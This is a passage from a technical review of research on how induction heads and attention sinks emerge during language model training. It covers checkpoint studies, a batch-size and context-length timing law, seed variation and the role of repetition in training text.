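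Xu argues that induction heads and sinks form in two separate events, because it took 11 times as many tokens in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE, for half of all heads to become sinks as for three induction heads to form. This compares the third induction head with the 128th sink. At the checkpoint where Pythia 1B first has three induction heads, 11 percent of its heads are already sinks, and OLMoE has a few sinks along with five induction heads at its first checkpoint. The order is clear only in OLMo, which had three induction heads and essentially no sinks at 23 billion tokens. Its share of sinks was 7 percent at 117 billion tokens and 70 percent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the study. Xu describes this as a sharp transition, but it could have been gradual over the 147 billion tokens in between.

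Sinks can form much sooner than in OLMo, where the rise took place between updates 56,000 and 126,000. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), they appeared in small models between 1,000 and 2,000 updates, and later when the learning rate was lower. The studies define a sink differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The location of sinks varies less. Xu found none in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, and the first sinks formed in the middle of the network. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle and late layers of models with the Pythia 410M architecture. Adding a gate after the attention step suppressed most of this rise.

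### Heads that drop out and heads that join

In all three models, every head that became a sink remained one, but some induction heads dropped out. The heads that pass as induction heads at formation and those that pass at the end overlap by about a third. Head counts worked out from the overlaps and circuit sizes that Xu reports show different histories behind that figure.

| Model | Heads at formation | Of these, still above the cut-off at the end | Joined later | Final circuit | Overlap |
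|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 6 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 of 7 |

OLMo kept the one induction head in its first circuit and gained two more. Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their first five, including some of the strongest. The two most selective heads in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens scored 165 and 156, but by the end of training they scored 3 and 1. With circuits this small, a single head makes a large difference to the overlap. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moved the cut-off between 30 and 100.

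A head that no longer attends like an induction head might still contribute to induction, so Xu removed the lost heads and measured accuracy on the test sequences, with random heads from the same layers as controls. In Pythia, removing the three lost heads when they formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become attention sinks, and removing them changed accuracy by +0.3 points, no more than removing random heads did.

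In OLMoE, removing the lost heads still lowered the score by 4.0 points at the end of training. One of them had become a sink, and removing it alone made almost no difference. Another had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and removing it alone lowered the score by 3.1 points. A head outside this group had been a duplicate-token head throughout training and never qualified as an induction head, yet removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Duplicate-token heads perform the first step in one version of the induction circuit (Q-composition), so these heads may have changed roles within the circuit. Xu did not trace the connections between the heads, which would be needed to confirm this.

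The evidence for the duplicate-token explanation also comes from one model. In addition, a final accuracy of 4 or 5 percent leaves little room for differences. OLMoE's accuracy is 4.8 percent, and it falls by 4.0 points when the lost heads are removed and by 4.3 when the late joiners are removed. These drops add up to more than 4.8 points, so the effects of the two groups must overlap, and neither drop measures a group's separate contribution.

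### Stable function, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues found similar replacements in Pythia 160M. One head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in a later layer replaced the main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

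To test whether the method had changed along with the heads, the group measured how much each step of the circuit for the two names contributed at successive checkpoints. Induction and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, a second set of heads passes this information on, and name-mover heads copy the other name. Once the circuit had formed, each step generally accounted for more than half of the effect it could have had, and the last step for more than 70 percent. This held in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles. Because the group selected the heads at each checkpoint by their function, the result shows that the roles persist, whichever heads fill them. Unlike the circuits in the larger models, the one in Pythia 160M did not use duplicate-token heads.

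Larger models generally kept a more constant set of components from one checkpoint to the next, though the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of components of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. In the companion paper, Xu found only three to six induction heads in each model tested. The two results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues counted every component needed for a task, while Xu counted only heads with one attention pattern.

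Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable even though the heads that carry it out change. The change in heads is well supported, but the ablations raise doubt about whether the ability is stable. At formation, removing the early heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points in Pythia and 10.3 in OLMoE, so both models must have been getting at least 10 percent of the test sequences right. By the end of training they got 4.05 and 4.80 percent right. Induction on random tokens therefore persisted but became much weaker. The models did not necessarily make less use of repetition in real text, where other cues can help, and Xu did not repeat the natural-text test at each checkpoint.

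It is also unclear how much of the turnover is particular to these runs. In the companion paper, Xu trained a model with 51 million weights six times with different seeds, on children's stories mixed with a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, each with different heads. In one of them, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 percent, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu therefore expects that a second run of a billion-weight model would lose and gain different heads. A researcher who finds an induction circuit at one checkpoint can expect later checkpoints to have one too, but has to search again for the heads that form it.

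## Training runs repeated with other seeds, sizes, batches and context lengths

Batch size, context length, training text and architecture all differ between the released model families, so comparing them can't show which of these determines when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. They concluded that batch size and context length together predict when the heads form, and that model size has no effect. The evidence that batch size and context length predict the timing is good within the range of settings they tried, but the evidence that model size has no effect is weaker, because a twofold effect would also fit their data.

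### The thirty-five models

They used the GPT-2 design in three sizes.

| Weights | Layers | Heads per layer | Batch sizes (sequences) | Context lengths (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2 | 8 | 4 to 512 | 4 to 2,048 |
| 125 million | 12 | 12 | 16 to 256 | 32 to 2,048 |
| 350 million | 24 | 16 | 16 to 256 | 32 to 2,048 |

Every model trained for a single pass over one billion tokens from the English part of CC100, a collection of web pages. The group saved 30 checkpoints per run, fitted three joined lines to the prefix-matching score, and took the point where the first two lines meet as the emergence point.

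In the 50-million-parameter model, they varied the batch size with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, then varied the context length with the batch fixed at 16 sequences. They count 18 runs, but both series include the setting with batch 16 and context 1,024, so there may be only 17 different runs. The two larger models had seven runs each.

Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads, so the group left those three runs out. The group also added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, bringing the total to 35.

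Induction heads appeared after fewer updates with each increase in batch size, across the eight sizes tested, and with each increase in context length. Longer contexts also made the prefix-matching score climb faster once it had started, while batch size had no consistent effect on the climb. The group attributes the faster climb to longer texts containing more repeated word pairs. Varying only the share of sequences with such repeats changed the speed of the climb but did not significantly change the emergence point.

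### The timing law

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these quantities. With *U* for the number of updates before induction heads emerge, *B* for the batch size and *C* for the context length, the result is

$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000$$

Written for *N*, the number of tokens, the same law is

$$N=U\,B\,C=T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

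For the Pythia models, *B* is 1,024 and *C* is 2,048, so *B*^0.37 is 13.0 and *C*^0.62 is 113. Their product is about 1,470, and dividing 574,000 by it gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the two factors are 2.79 and 73.5, and their product is 205. The law then gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The observed average over three seeds with these settings was about 3,200 updates.

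The Pythia models should therefore form induction heads after one-seventh as many updates as the small-batch model, but after 18 times as many tokens.

### Fewer updates but more tokens

Doubling the batch size or context length cuts the number of updates by less than half, so the number of tokens rises. Doubling the batch size multiplies updates by 2^−0.37, or 0.77, and tokens by 2^0.63, or 1.55. Doubling the context length multiplies updates by 0.65 and tokens by 1.30.

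Under the law, induction heads form at a constant value of *U B*^0.37 *C*^0.62, which the group calls token-weighted updates, where *U* is the number of updates, *B* the batch size and *C* the context length. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the tokens per update halves the updates needed and leaves the total token count unchanged, while an exponent of 0 would mean that the update count stays the same and the token count doubles. Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so neither the update count nor the token count alone determines when induction heads form.

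The returns may diminish because each update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction of weight change that lowers the loss fastest, computed from one batch. Averaging over four times as many sequences halves the random error in the estimate, and once the estimate is close to exact, more sequences add little. Aoyama and colleagues connect this to the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch speeds up training too little to justify the extra computation. They observed that the emergence point hardly moved once the batch size exceeded 128.

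Forming induction heads in fewer updates does not make a model better either. With a context of 1,024 tokens and training fixed at one billion tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose with larger batches. A batch size of 512 allows only about 1,900 updates, and induction heads formed after about 810 of them, more than 40 percent of the way through training. With a batch size of 16, they formed about 5 percent of the way through.

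### Six settings with three seeds

The group trained six of the settings with two more seeds each to see how much chance affects the emergence point. They report means and standard deviations in logarithms without naming the base. Only base 10 fits, since 3.507 is about 3,200 updates in base 10 and only 33 in natural logarithms. The table converts these figures to updates and percentages and adds the law's prediction.

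| Batch | Context | Observed updates | Observed tokens | Standard deviation in logs | As a percentage | Updates from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 0.060 | 15 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 million | 0.064 | 16 | 6,610 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million | 0.029 | 7 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million | 0.008 | 2 | 1,820 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 0.023 | 5 | 1,300 |
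| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 0.034 | 8 | 780 |

Results typically differ by about 10 percent between seeds and by a factor of 25 between settings. Batch size and context length matter far more than the seed.

The individual percentages are less reliable. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, and the true one could easily be half as large or several times larger. The checkpoints are also far apart. Above 100 million tokens, the group saved one every 100 million, so with a batch of 128, the checkpoints nearest the observed 970 updates are at about 760 and 1,530. Fitting lines to the curve can place the knot between checkpoints, but seeds measured at the same few points may look more alike than they are.

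The seed check seems to cover only the smallest model, since neither larger model used a batch size of 512. So the variation between seeds at 125 or 350 million weights is unknown.

All 18 of these runs formed induction heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four seeds of a separate two-layer model. All four also formed at least one previous-token head and one induction head, and two of them formed two of each.

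### Where the law bends

The law also predicts some of the results in the table poorly. For a batch of 128 and a context of 1,024, it predicts 1,300 updates, 34 percent more than the 970 observed. For a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048, it predicts 1,820 updates, but the observed number was 2,870, 58 percent more. Both errors are several times larger than the variation between seeds, so they probably come from the form of the law.

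The results in the table don't follow a single power law, because the exponents shrink as the batch size and context length grow. The number of updates falls as 1/*B*^0.58 between batches of 16 and 128, but only as 1/*B*^0.13 between 128 and 512. For context length, the exponent is 0.80 between 64 and 256 tokens, 0.53 between 256 and 1,024, and 0.16 between 1,024 and 2,048. The benefit of using more tokens per update seems to run out, as the critical batch size would suggest.

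Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the law to only the six settings, separately for each seed. The exponent for batch size averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.026 between seeds. The 95 percent interval from the main fit is 0.29 to 0.45, so chance would not easily explain the difference between the two estimates. A curve that flattens would produce this difference, because its average slope depends on the settings sampled.

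In another series of runs, with a batch size of 128 and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens, the trend seemed to reverse at the longest contexts, with induction heads forming later again. The group suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, an effect other researchers have isolated in an artificial recall task. The group also accepts that the law may hold only in the range where larger updates still help.

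The law assumes that the effects of batch size and context length multiply. In the main experiment, on the 50-million-parameter model, the group varied batch size at one context length and context length at one batch size. This provides little evidence on whether the effects multiply when both settings are large, as they are in Pythia and most modern models.

### How well the law predicts

The group reports a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. Much of this correlation comes from the product *B* × *C*, which both numbers contain and which varies by a factor of about 4,000 across the 35 models.

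Across the six settings in the table, induction heads formed after 810 to 20,300 updates, so a rule that they always form after the same number of updates would be badly wrong. That rule would predict a number of tokens equal to a constant times *B* × *C*. Even so, the logarithm of its prediction has a correlation of 0.98 with the logarithm of the observed number across the six settings, almost as high as the law's.

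Predicting updates is a fairer test. The group split the 35 models into five sets of seven and predicted each set from a law fitted to the other 28. The law explained between 0.77 and 0.93 of the variation in updates in the held-out models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This is a good result, but many held-out models have the same batch size and context length as a model in the fit. The test therefore shows that the law can fill gaps between known settings, and is weaker evidence for how well it predicts new ones.

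The law also depends on how emergence is measured. When the group used recall accuracy instead of the prefix-matching score, the exponents rose to 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context length. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the recall fit predicts emergence at about 9,200 updates and the prefix-matching fit at about 2,800. For Pythia's settings, they predict about 450 and 390. A model trained with small batches can thus attend to the right token long before it ranks that token first, but the delay nearly disappears with large batches.

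### Whether model size matters

Aoyama and colleagues first included the number of weights in the fit, but dropped it from the final law after finding an exponent of −0.003 (p = 0.97).

The estimated exponent is near zero, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so the data do not rule out an effect of model size. The largest model has 138 times as many weights as the smallest (6.9 billion versus 50 million), so it could need anywhere from about half as many updates (138^−0.130 = 0.53) to almost twice as many (138^0.125 = 1.85). That range is wide compared with the 10 percent variation between seeds.

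Measuring emergence by the average rank of the correct token gave an estimate of 0.13 for size, which would mean emergence 1.9 times later in the largest model. The interval for this estimate also includes zero, but it is wide enough to allow a factor of five.

The size estimate is also limited because every model above 350 million weights belongs to the Pythia suite. All six Pythia models have the same batch size, context length and training text, and no GPT-2 model in the fit shares those settings. If something about Pythia other than size made induction heads form early or late, it could look like an effect of size in the fit or hide a real one. The training text could be such a factor, since the Pile repeats word pairs more often than CC100.

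The Pythia suite should give the cleanest comparison across sizes, because its models vary in size by a factor of about 100 while the settings stay fixed. But its early checkpoints are so far apart that they could hide an almost twofold difference in timing between sizes. The three GPT-2 sizes have closer checkpoints, at least in the runs with small batches, but they cover only a sevenfold range.

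The group reports that the law holds from 50 million to 7 billion weights and from 500 to 2 million tokens per update. These ranges span about two orders of magnitude (a factor of 140) and three and a half (a factor of 4,000), not the more than three and five that the group claims. The evidence gives good support to the weaker claim that model size matters much less than batch size or context length.

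### Learning rate and the 2022 window

Aoyama and colleagues trained all their models with the same peak learning rate, 0.0005, and do not name the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size. In such runs, a larger batch might make induction heads form even earlier than the law predicts.

The learning rate at which induction heads formed also differed between settings. It rose over the first 1 percent of each run, or 10 million tokens, and then fell along a cosine curve. All six settings in the table formed induction heads after the rise. The learning rate was still close to its peak when the heads formed with a batch of 16, but it had fallen to about 60 percent of its peak with a batch of 512, assuming the curve ended at zero. This difference could explain part of the apparent flattening at large batches.

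The models in the 2022 survey by Olsson and colleagues had a context of 8,192 tokens and about 128 sequences per batch. For those values, the law also predicts a date, about 360 updates or 0.37 billion tokens into training. The survey's two ranges start at 1 billion and 2.5 billion tokens, so the prediction is too early by a factor of nearly three even for the start of the earlier range, and almost seven for the start of the later one.

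Several differences could account for this. The survey's context is four times longer than any in the fit, and longer contexts may stop helping at that length. In its small models, the learning rate was still rising at 0.37 billion tokens, only a quarter of the way to its peak. Finally, the law gives the point where prefix matching starts to rise, while the survey chose its window from the in-context learning score. None of the runs separates these explanations.

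### The PolyPythias

Testing timing properly across seeds and sizes requires many seeds at several sizes, with everything else held constant. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the largest public collection of such runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. With the original runs, this makes ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all, each with the usual 154 checkpoints. The seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, two seeds don't share the same sequences.

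They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, how well a simple classifier could read grammatical information from the models' internal vectors, and statistics of the weights. At every model size, most of these measures began to change around update 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. They connect this point to induction heads by citing Olsson and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues, but did not measure any attention heads. They leave to future work whether the heads in each seed form together with the changes they measured.

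No one appears to have published a measurement of induction heads across these seeds. Michaelov and colleagues used the collection to compare word probabilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses it to compare the predictions of five seeds per size, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses it to study heads that help Pythia 14M tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word.

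The available results suggest that seeds agree closely early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues assigned every checkpoint to one of five states according to statistics of its weights. In the 14-million-parameter model, the first change of state came at update 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 700 between seeds. It came at 7,000 and 6,000 in the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, with similar variation, and at 2,000 in every seed of the 160-million-parameter model. These changes come later than induction heads in Pythia, so they can't be used as a proxy for induction heads, but the variation of 10 to 14 percent in the three smallest models is close to what Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads.

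The 410-million-parameter model was much less regular. Its first change came at update 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600, even after the researchers excluded seeds 3 and 4. Those two seeds had sudden spikes in loss and large drops in accuracy, and they were the only outliers among the 50 runs. A researcher who trained only one copy of this model and happened to get one of them would have been misled about the later part of its development.

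### Previous-token heads across Pythia seeds

The closest substitute for the missing measurement covers previous-token heads, the other half of the induction circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured these heads in nine seeds each of the Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each head's score was its average attention from each token to the previous one, on sentences from ten English stories. Trott took the highest-scoring head in each model at 16 checkpoints.

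Models of the same size trained with different seeds had nearly identical curves, with an average correlation of 0.99. The average correlation between models of different sizes was 0.95. A single smooth curve that depended only on the number of updates explained 95 percent of the variation across all 36 models. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because most checkpoints come at or before update 512, when the scores are still low, and any two curves that stay flat and then jump will correlate strongly.

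Trott puts the onset of previous-token heads between updates 512 and 2,000, though the upper limit comes from the fitted curve because none of the listed checkpoints fall between 1,000 and 50,000. The law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads emerge in Pythia at about update 390. Induction heads normally depend on previous-token heads, so 390 is too early if previous-token heads do not form until after update 512. The flattening in the six settings also suggests that the law predicts too few updates for large batches and long contexts. Studies that date Pythia's induction heads to around update 1,000 may therefore be closer, although part of the gap arises because the law dates the start of the climb and those studies date a threshold partway up.

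Larger models formed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and ended higher. The exponent for onset was −0.18, which means the 410-million-parameter models began about 1.8 times earlier than the 14-million-parameter ones if Trott used the same base of logarithm for updates and model size. The interval reported by Aoyama and colleagues does not rule out an effect of about this size. The difference is also smaller than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimate depends on small differences in scores at the same few checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models generally go through their phases earlier. Both findings come from the same suite, but they make it less likely that size has no effect.

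The location of the heads was much less predictable than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they were somewhat more likely to be in the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not remove any to see what they contribute.

### Closer checkpoints

The public checkpoints have a gap between updates 512 and 1,000, so neither the PolyPythias nor Trott's measurements can precisely date a change in that interval. Retraining a small model with more frequent checkpoints closes the gap and takes modest compute. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a new run of Pythia 14M that saved a checkpoint every 100 updates for the first 20,000, so the researchers could follow its induction heads as they formed. This single run dates changes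 more precisely but doesn't show how much seeds differ.

Van der Wal and colleagues mention an older collection of ten GPT-2 runs, with five seeds at each of two sizes and 600 checkpoints per run. Michaelov and colleagues used eight of these runs, leaving out one seed because its larger model has a known fault. Their checkpoints include updates 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,000. Each update covers about half a million tokens, or 512 sequences if the context is GPT-2's usual 1,024 tokens. For those settings, the law predicts induction heads after about 780 updates in both the 117-million-parameter and the 345-million-parameter model.

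## Changing how often the training text repeats itself

The timing law of Aoyama and colleagues treats the training text as fixed. But an induction head lowers the loss only where text repeats, so a model trained on text without repetition should not form one. Researchers have tested this by varying how repetitive the text is, by tracing heads back to particular training passages, and by removing the loss on tokens that copying would predict. Their results agree that repetition determines whether induction heads form and how strong they become, but agree less on whether it affects when they form.

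### Passages with and without a repeated pair

Aoyama and colleagues first worked with natural text. They divided it into passages as long as the model's context and selected passages so that a fixed share contained at least one pair of tokens, A B, that appeared again later in the passage. They kept batch size and context length the same. Nearly every 1,024-token passage contains such a repeat, so they used 64 tokens, because passages with and without a repeat are both common at that length.

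When only 30 percent of passages had a repeated pair, the model formed no induction heads. Above that, a larger share made prefix-matching scores climb more steeply and end higher. The share's correlation was 0.93 with the steepness (p = 0.002) and −0.64 with the emergence point (p = 0.12). The group concluded that repetition affects how strong the heads become but not when they emerge.

The evidence that repetition affects strength is better than the evidence that it doesn't affect timing. The p-values correspond to only seven runs, so a correlation of −0.64 could well reflect a real tendency for heads to form earlier in more repetitive text. The conclusion about timing also depends on how the heads' formation is dated, because a slower climb from the same start would reach any fixed threshold later. Selecting passages may also change more than repetition, since texts without any repeated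 pairs probably differ from others in subject and style.

Lack of repetition probably also explains why models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads. More than 95 percent of passages that short contain no repeated pair. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because the timing law predicts that induction heads would form after about 9 million tokens with a batch of 16 and a context of 16, and the runs lasted a billion tokens.

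### Frequency and reliability

Whether a passage contains a repeated pair is a crude measure, so the group defined two finer ones. Frequency, written P(A, B, …, A), is the share of tokens in a passage that have already occurred in it. Reliability, written P(B | A, B, …, A), is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Both measures refine burstiness, a term from earlier experiments with image-label tasks for the tendency of items to come in clusters.

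In the ten-token passage A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the passage. Two of the four repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

With *P*_A for frequency and *P*_B for reliability, the calculation for a passage *s* is

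$$P_A=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad P_B=\frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

where *c*(*w*) is the number of times token *w* occurs in the passage and *c*(*b*) the number of times the pair *b* does.

To control both measures, the group generated its own text. It counted how often each of 10,000 tokens follows each other one in the web corpus CC100, and sampled 64-token passages from these statistics. The first half of each passage contains no repeated token. In the second half, each token repeats an earlier one with probability *P*_A, and a repeated token is followed by the same token as before with probability *P*_B. The group trained one model on each of the 60 combinations of ten frequencies (*P*_A) from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities (*P*_B) from 0.1 to 0.9.

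### The boundary

The best prefix-matching score at the end of training was high in one region of the grid and near zero in the other. The group fitted the formula

$$\text{PS}=\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln P_A+1.251\ln P_B+2.322)\big)$$

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The typical error of the fit is about 0.14. Setting the predicted score to 0.5 gives the boundary

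$$P_B=0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

The boundary rises from a reliability of 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5 to 0.37 at 0.1, 0.48 at 0.05, and 0.89 at 0.01. If fewer than about 0.7 percent of tokens repeat, the formula gives a required reliability above 1, which is impossible, though the grid did not include frequencies that low.

The boundary marks the midpoint of a gradual transition, so some induction heads form just below it. At a frequency of 0.1, models formed induction heads at a reliability of 0.3, where the formula predicts a score of only 0.24.

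Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, while text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 did not, although both contain the same number of repeated pairs. In the fit, halving the reliability lowers the score as much as cutting the frequency to about a sixth. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1 the old continuation is wrong nine times out of ten, so a model gains little by copying it.

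### Where natural text falls

The group also measured frequency and reliability in four corpora. The table lists the results for text split into tokens by the GPT-2 tokenizer, along with the reliability that the boundary formula gives for each frequency.

| Corpus | Passage length | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| CC100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
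| FineWeb | 64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dolma | 64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC100 lies below the boundary at context lengths of 64 and 1,024 tokens, yet models trained on it formed induction heads at both lengths. The boundary therefore does not reliably predict whether models trained on a natural corpus will form them.

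Part of the mismatch arises because the group's settings apply only to the second half of each generated passage, so a setting of 0.35 means a frequency of about 0.17 over the whole passage. Correcting for this lowers the required reliability for CC100 at 64 tokens from 0.30 to 0.23, which is still more than three times the actual 0.07.

The rest may come from natural text repeating unevenly. Names and set phrases usually have the same continuation each time they recur, but common words such as "the" rarely do, so text with a low average repeat rate can still contain a smaller set of very reliable repeats. In the generated text, every token has the same chance of keeping its continuation. The group leaves open whether this is a sensible way to simulate language.

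The choice of tokenizer also affects repetition. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and those pieces repeat together whenever the word does. In three of the four corpora, frequency was highest with the T5 tokenizer, which has about 32,000 tokens, and lowest with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has about 128,000.

### Artificial languages

In a third experiment, the group replaced the statistics of CC100 with artificial languages to find out which other properties matter. The languages varied in three ways. The first was local dependency, meaning that the current token affects the probabilities of the next one. The second was whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, such as nouns or verbs. The third was the overall distribution of token frequencies, which was uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian, meaning that a few tokens are very common and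 most are rare, as in natural language. Categories can't exist without local dependency, which leaves nine of the twelve combinations.

With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, none of the nine languages produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, all six languages with local dependency did, regardless of their categories or distribution. The other properties mattered only near the boundary between settings where induction heads form and settings where they don't. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the Zipfian language with both local dependency and categories. A different seed could easily change the outcome this close to the boundary, and the group reports no repeated seeds for this experiment.

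How much local dependency matters depends on the metric. By the prefix-matching score, the three languages without it never produced induction heads, even when both measures were at 0.9. But those models scored high on logit attribution and on recall of the repeated token, so they had learned to copy. Their heads apparently copied without attending to the position used in the prefix-matching score. The researchers could not explain this but suggest that these heads may use another mechanism. The result for the Zipfian language near the boundary, by contrast, held on every metric.

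The metrics also gave conflicting results within the grid of 60 models. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, the prefix-matching score was very high, but logit attribution was only moderate and was lower than in some models trained on less repetitive text.

### Tracing heads to training passages

These experiments show which kinds of text produce induction heads, but not which passages of a real corpus do. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated the effect of individual training sequences on a single head. Their estimate uses influence functions, a statistical method for predicting how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more:

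$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *f* measures how strongly the head raises the logits of the correct tokens on repeated random sequences, *L*(*z*) is the loss on training sequence *z*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which the paper approximates. All derivatives are with respect to the head's weights. A sequence has high influence if training on it moves these weights in a direction that strengthens induction.

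They retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, saving checkpoints often. For each model, they scored the influence of every sequence from the period in which the strongest induction head formed, between 0.8 and 1.2 million sequences. They then trained again, either ignoring the most influential sequences (at most about 10 percent of the total) or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and extra copies made the heads form faster, while doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect. The final scores were about the same.

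The most influential sequences were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML, code, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Sequences chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others in the same model. The study traced induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found similar patterns, but did not retrain those models.

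This seems to contradict the finding by Aoyama and colleagues that repetition does not shift the timing. Some of the difference may come from the measures, since a slower climb can look like a delay. The interventions also differ, as Chen, Luo and Pan concentrated on the most influential tenth of the data, while Aoyama and colleagues counted any repeated pair in a passage.

Throughout training, influential sequences were about equally common and had about the same effect in each interval of 100 updates. To test this, the group replaced the influential sequences from updates 1,400 to 1,500 of Pythia 14M's training with influential ones from updates 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets strengthened induction more than random replacements did.

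The heads also kept developing when the group randomly ignored 95 percent of the sequences in this window, leaving about 51 per update instead of 1,024. The timing law predicts that a batch 20 times smaller would need about three times as many updates, so the heads should keep growing, but more slowly. They had already begun to form by update 1,400, however, so the result concerns their growth more than their first appearance.

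The group concludes that induction heads develop through steady accumulation rather than in response to a few special sequences. This makes a shared, unusually repetitive batch a less likely explanation for why the models in the 2022 survey formed induction heads at similar times.

The retrained runs also suggest that model size affects when induction heads form. The strongest head in Pythia 14M formed between updates 1,000 and 2,000, and the one in Pythia 160M formed before update 800. The larger model's head scored 0.51 at the end of its window, while the smaller model's scored 0.43 more than a thousand updates later. The two runs otherwise had the same settings, so size, or something that varies with it, probably made the difference. The pattern is less clear for the 70-million-weight model, which had reached only 0.30 by update 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect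 of size, but their smallest model had 50 million weights.

The group also had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential sequences for Pythia 14M and write programs that generate similar text. Inserting this synthetic text during training raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent. Patterns taken from Pythia 160M itself raised that model's score by less than 3 percent, so the patterns from Pythia 14M worked better for it. The same kinds of text therefore seem to help at every size tested.

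The set of heads that performed induction was less stable. In Pythia 14M, the same heads performed induction whether the group removed or added sequences. In Pythia 160M, one head lost 0.26 of its induction score under the interventions, while other heads seemed to perform induction in its place.

### Removing the loss on copied tokens

All of these studies change the training text or how much of it counts toward the loss. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, left the text intact and removed the benefit of copying. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on a token if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context. The model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. A stricter version also ignores the loss when the pairs are only similar, such as when the same word appears with and without a leading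 space.

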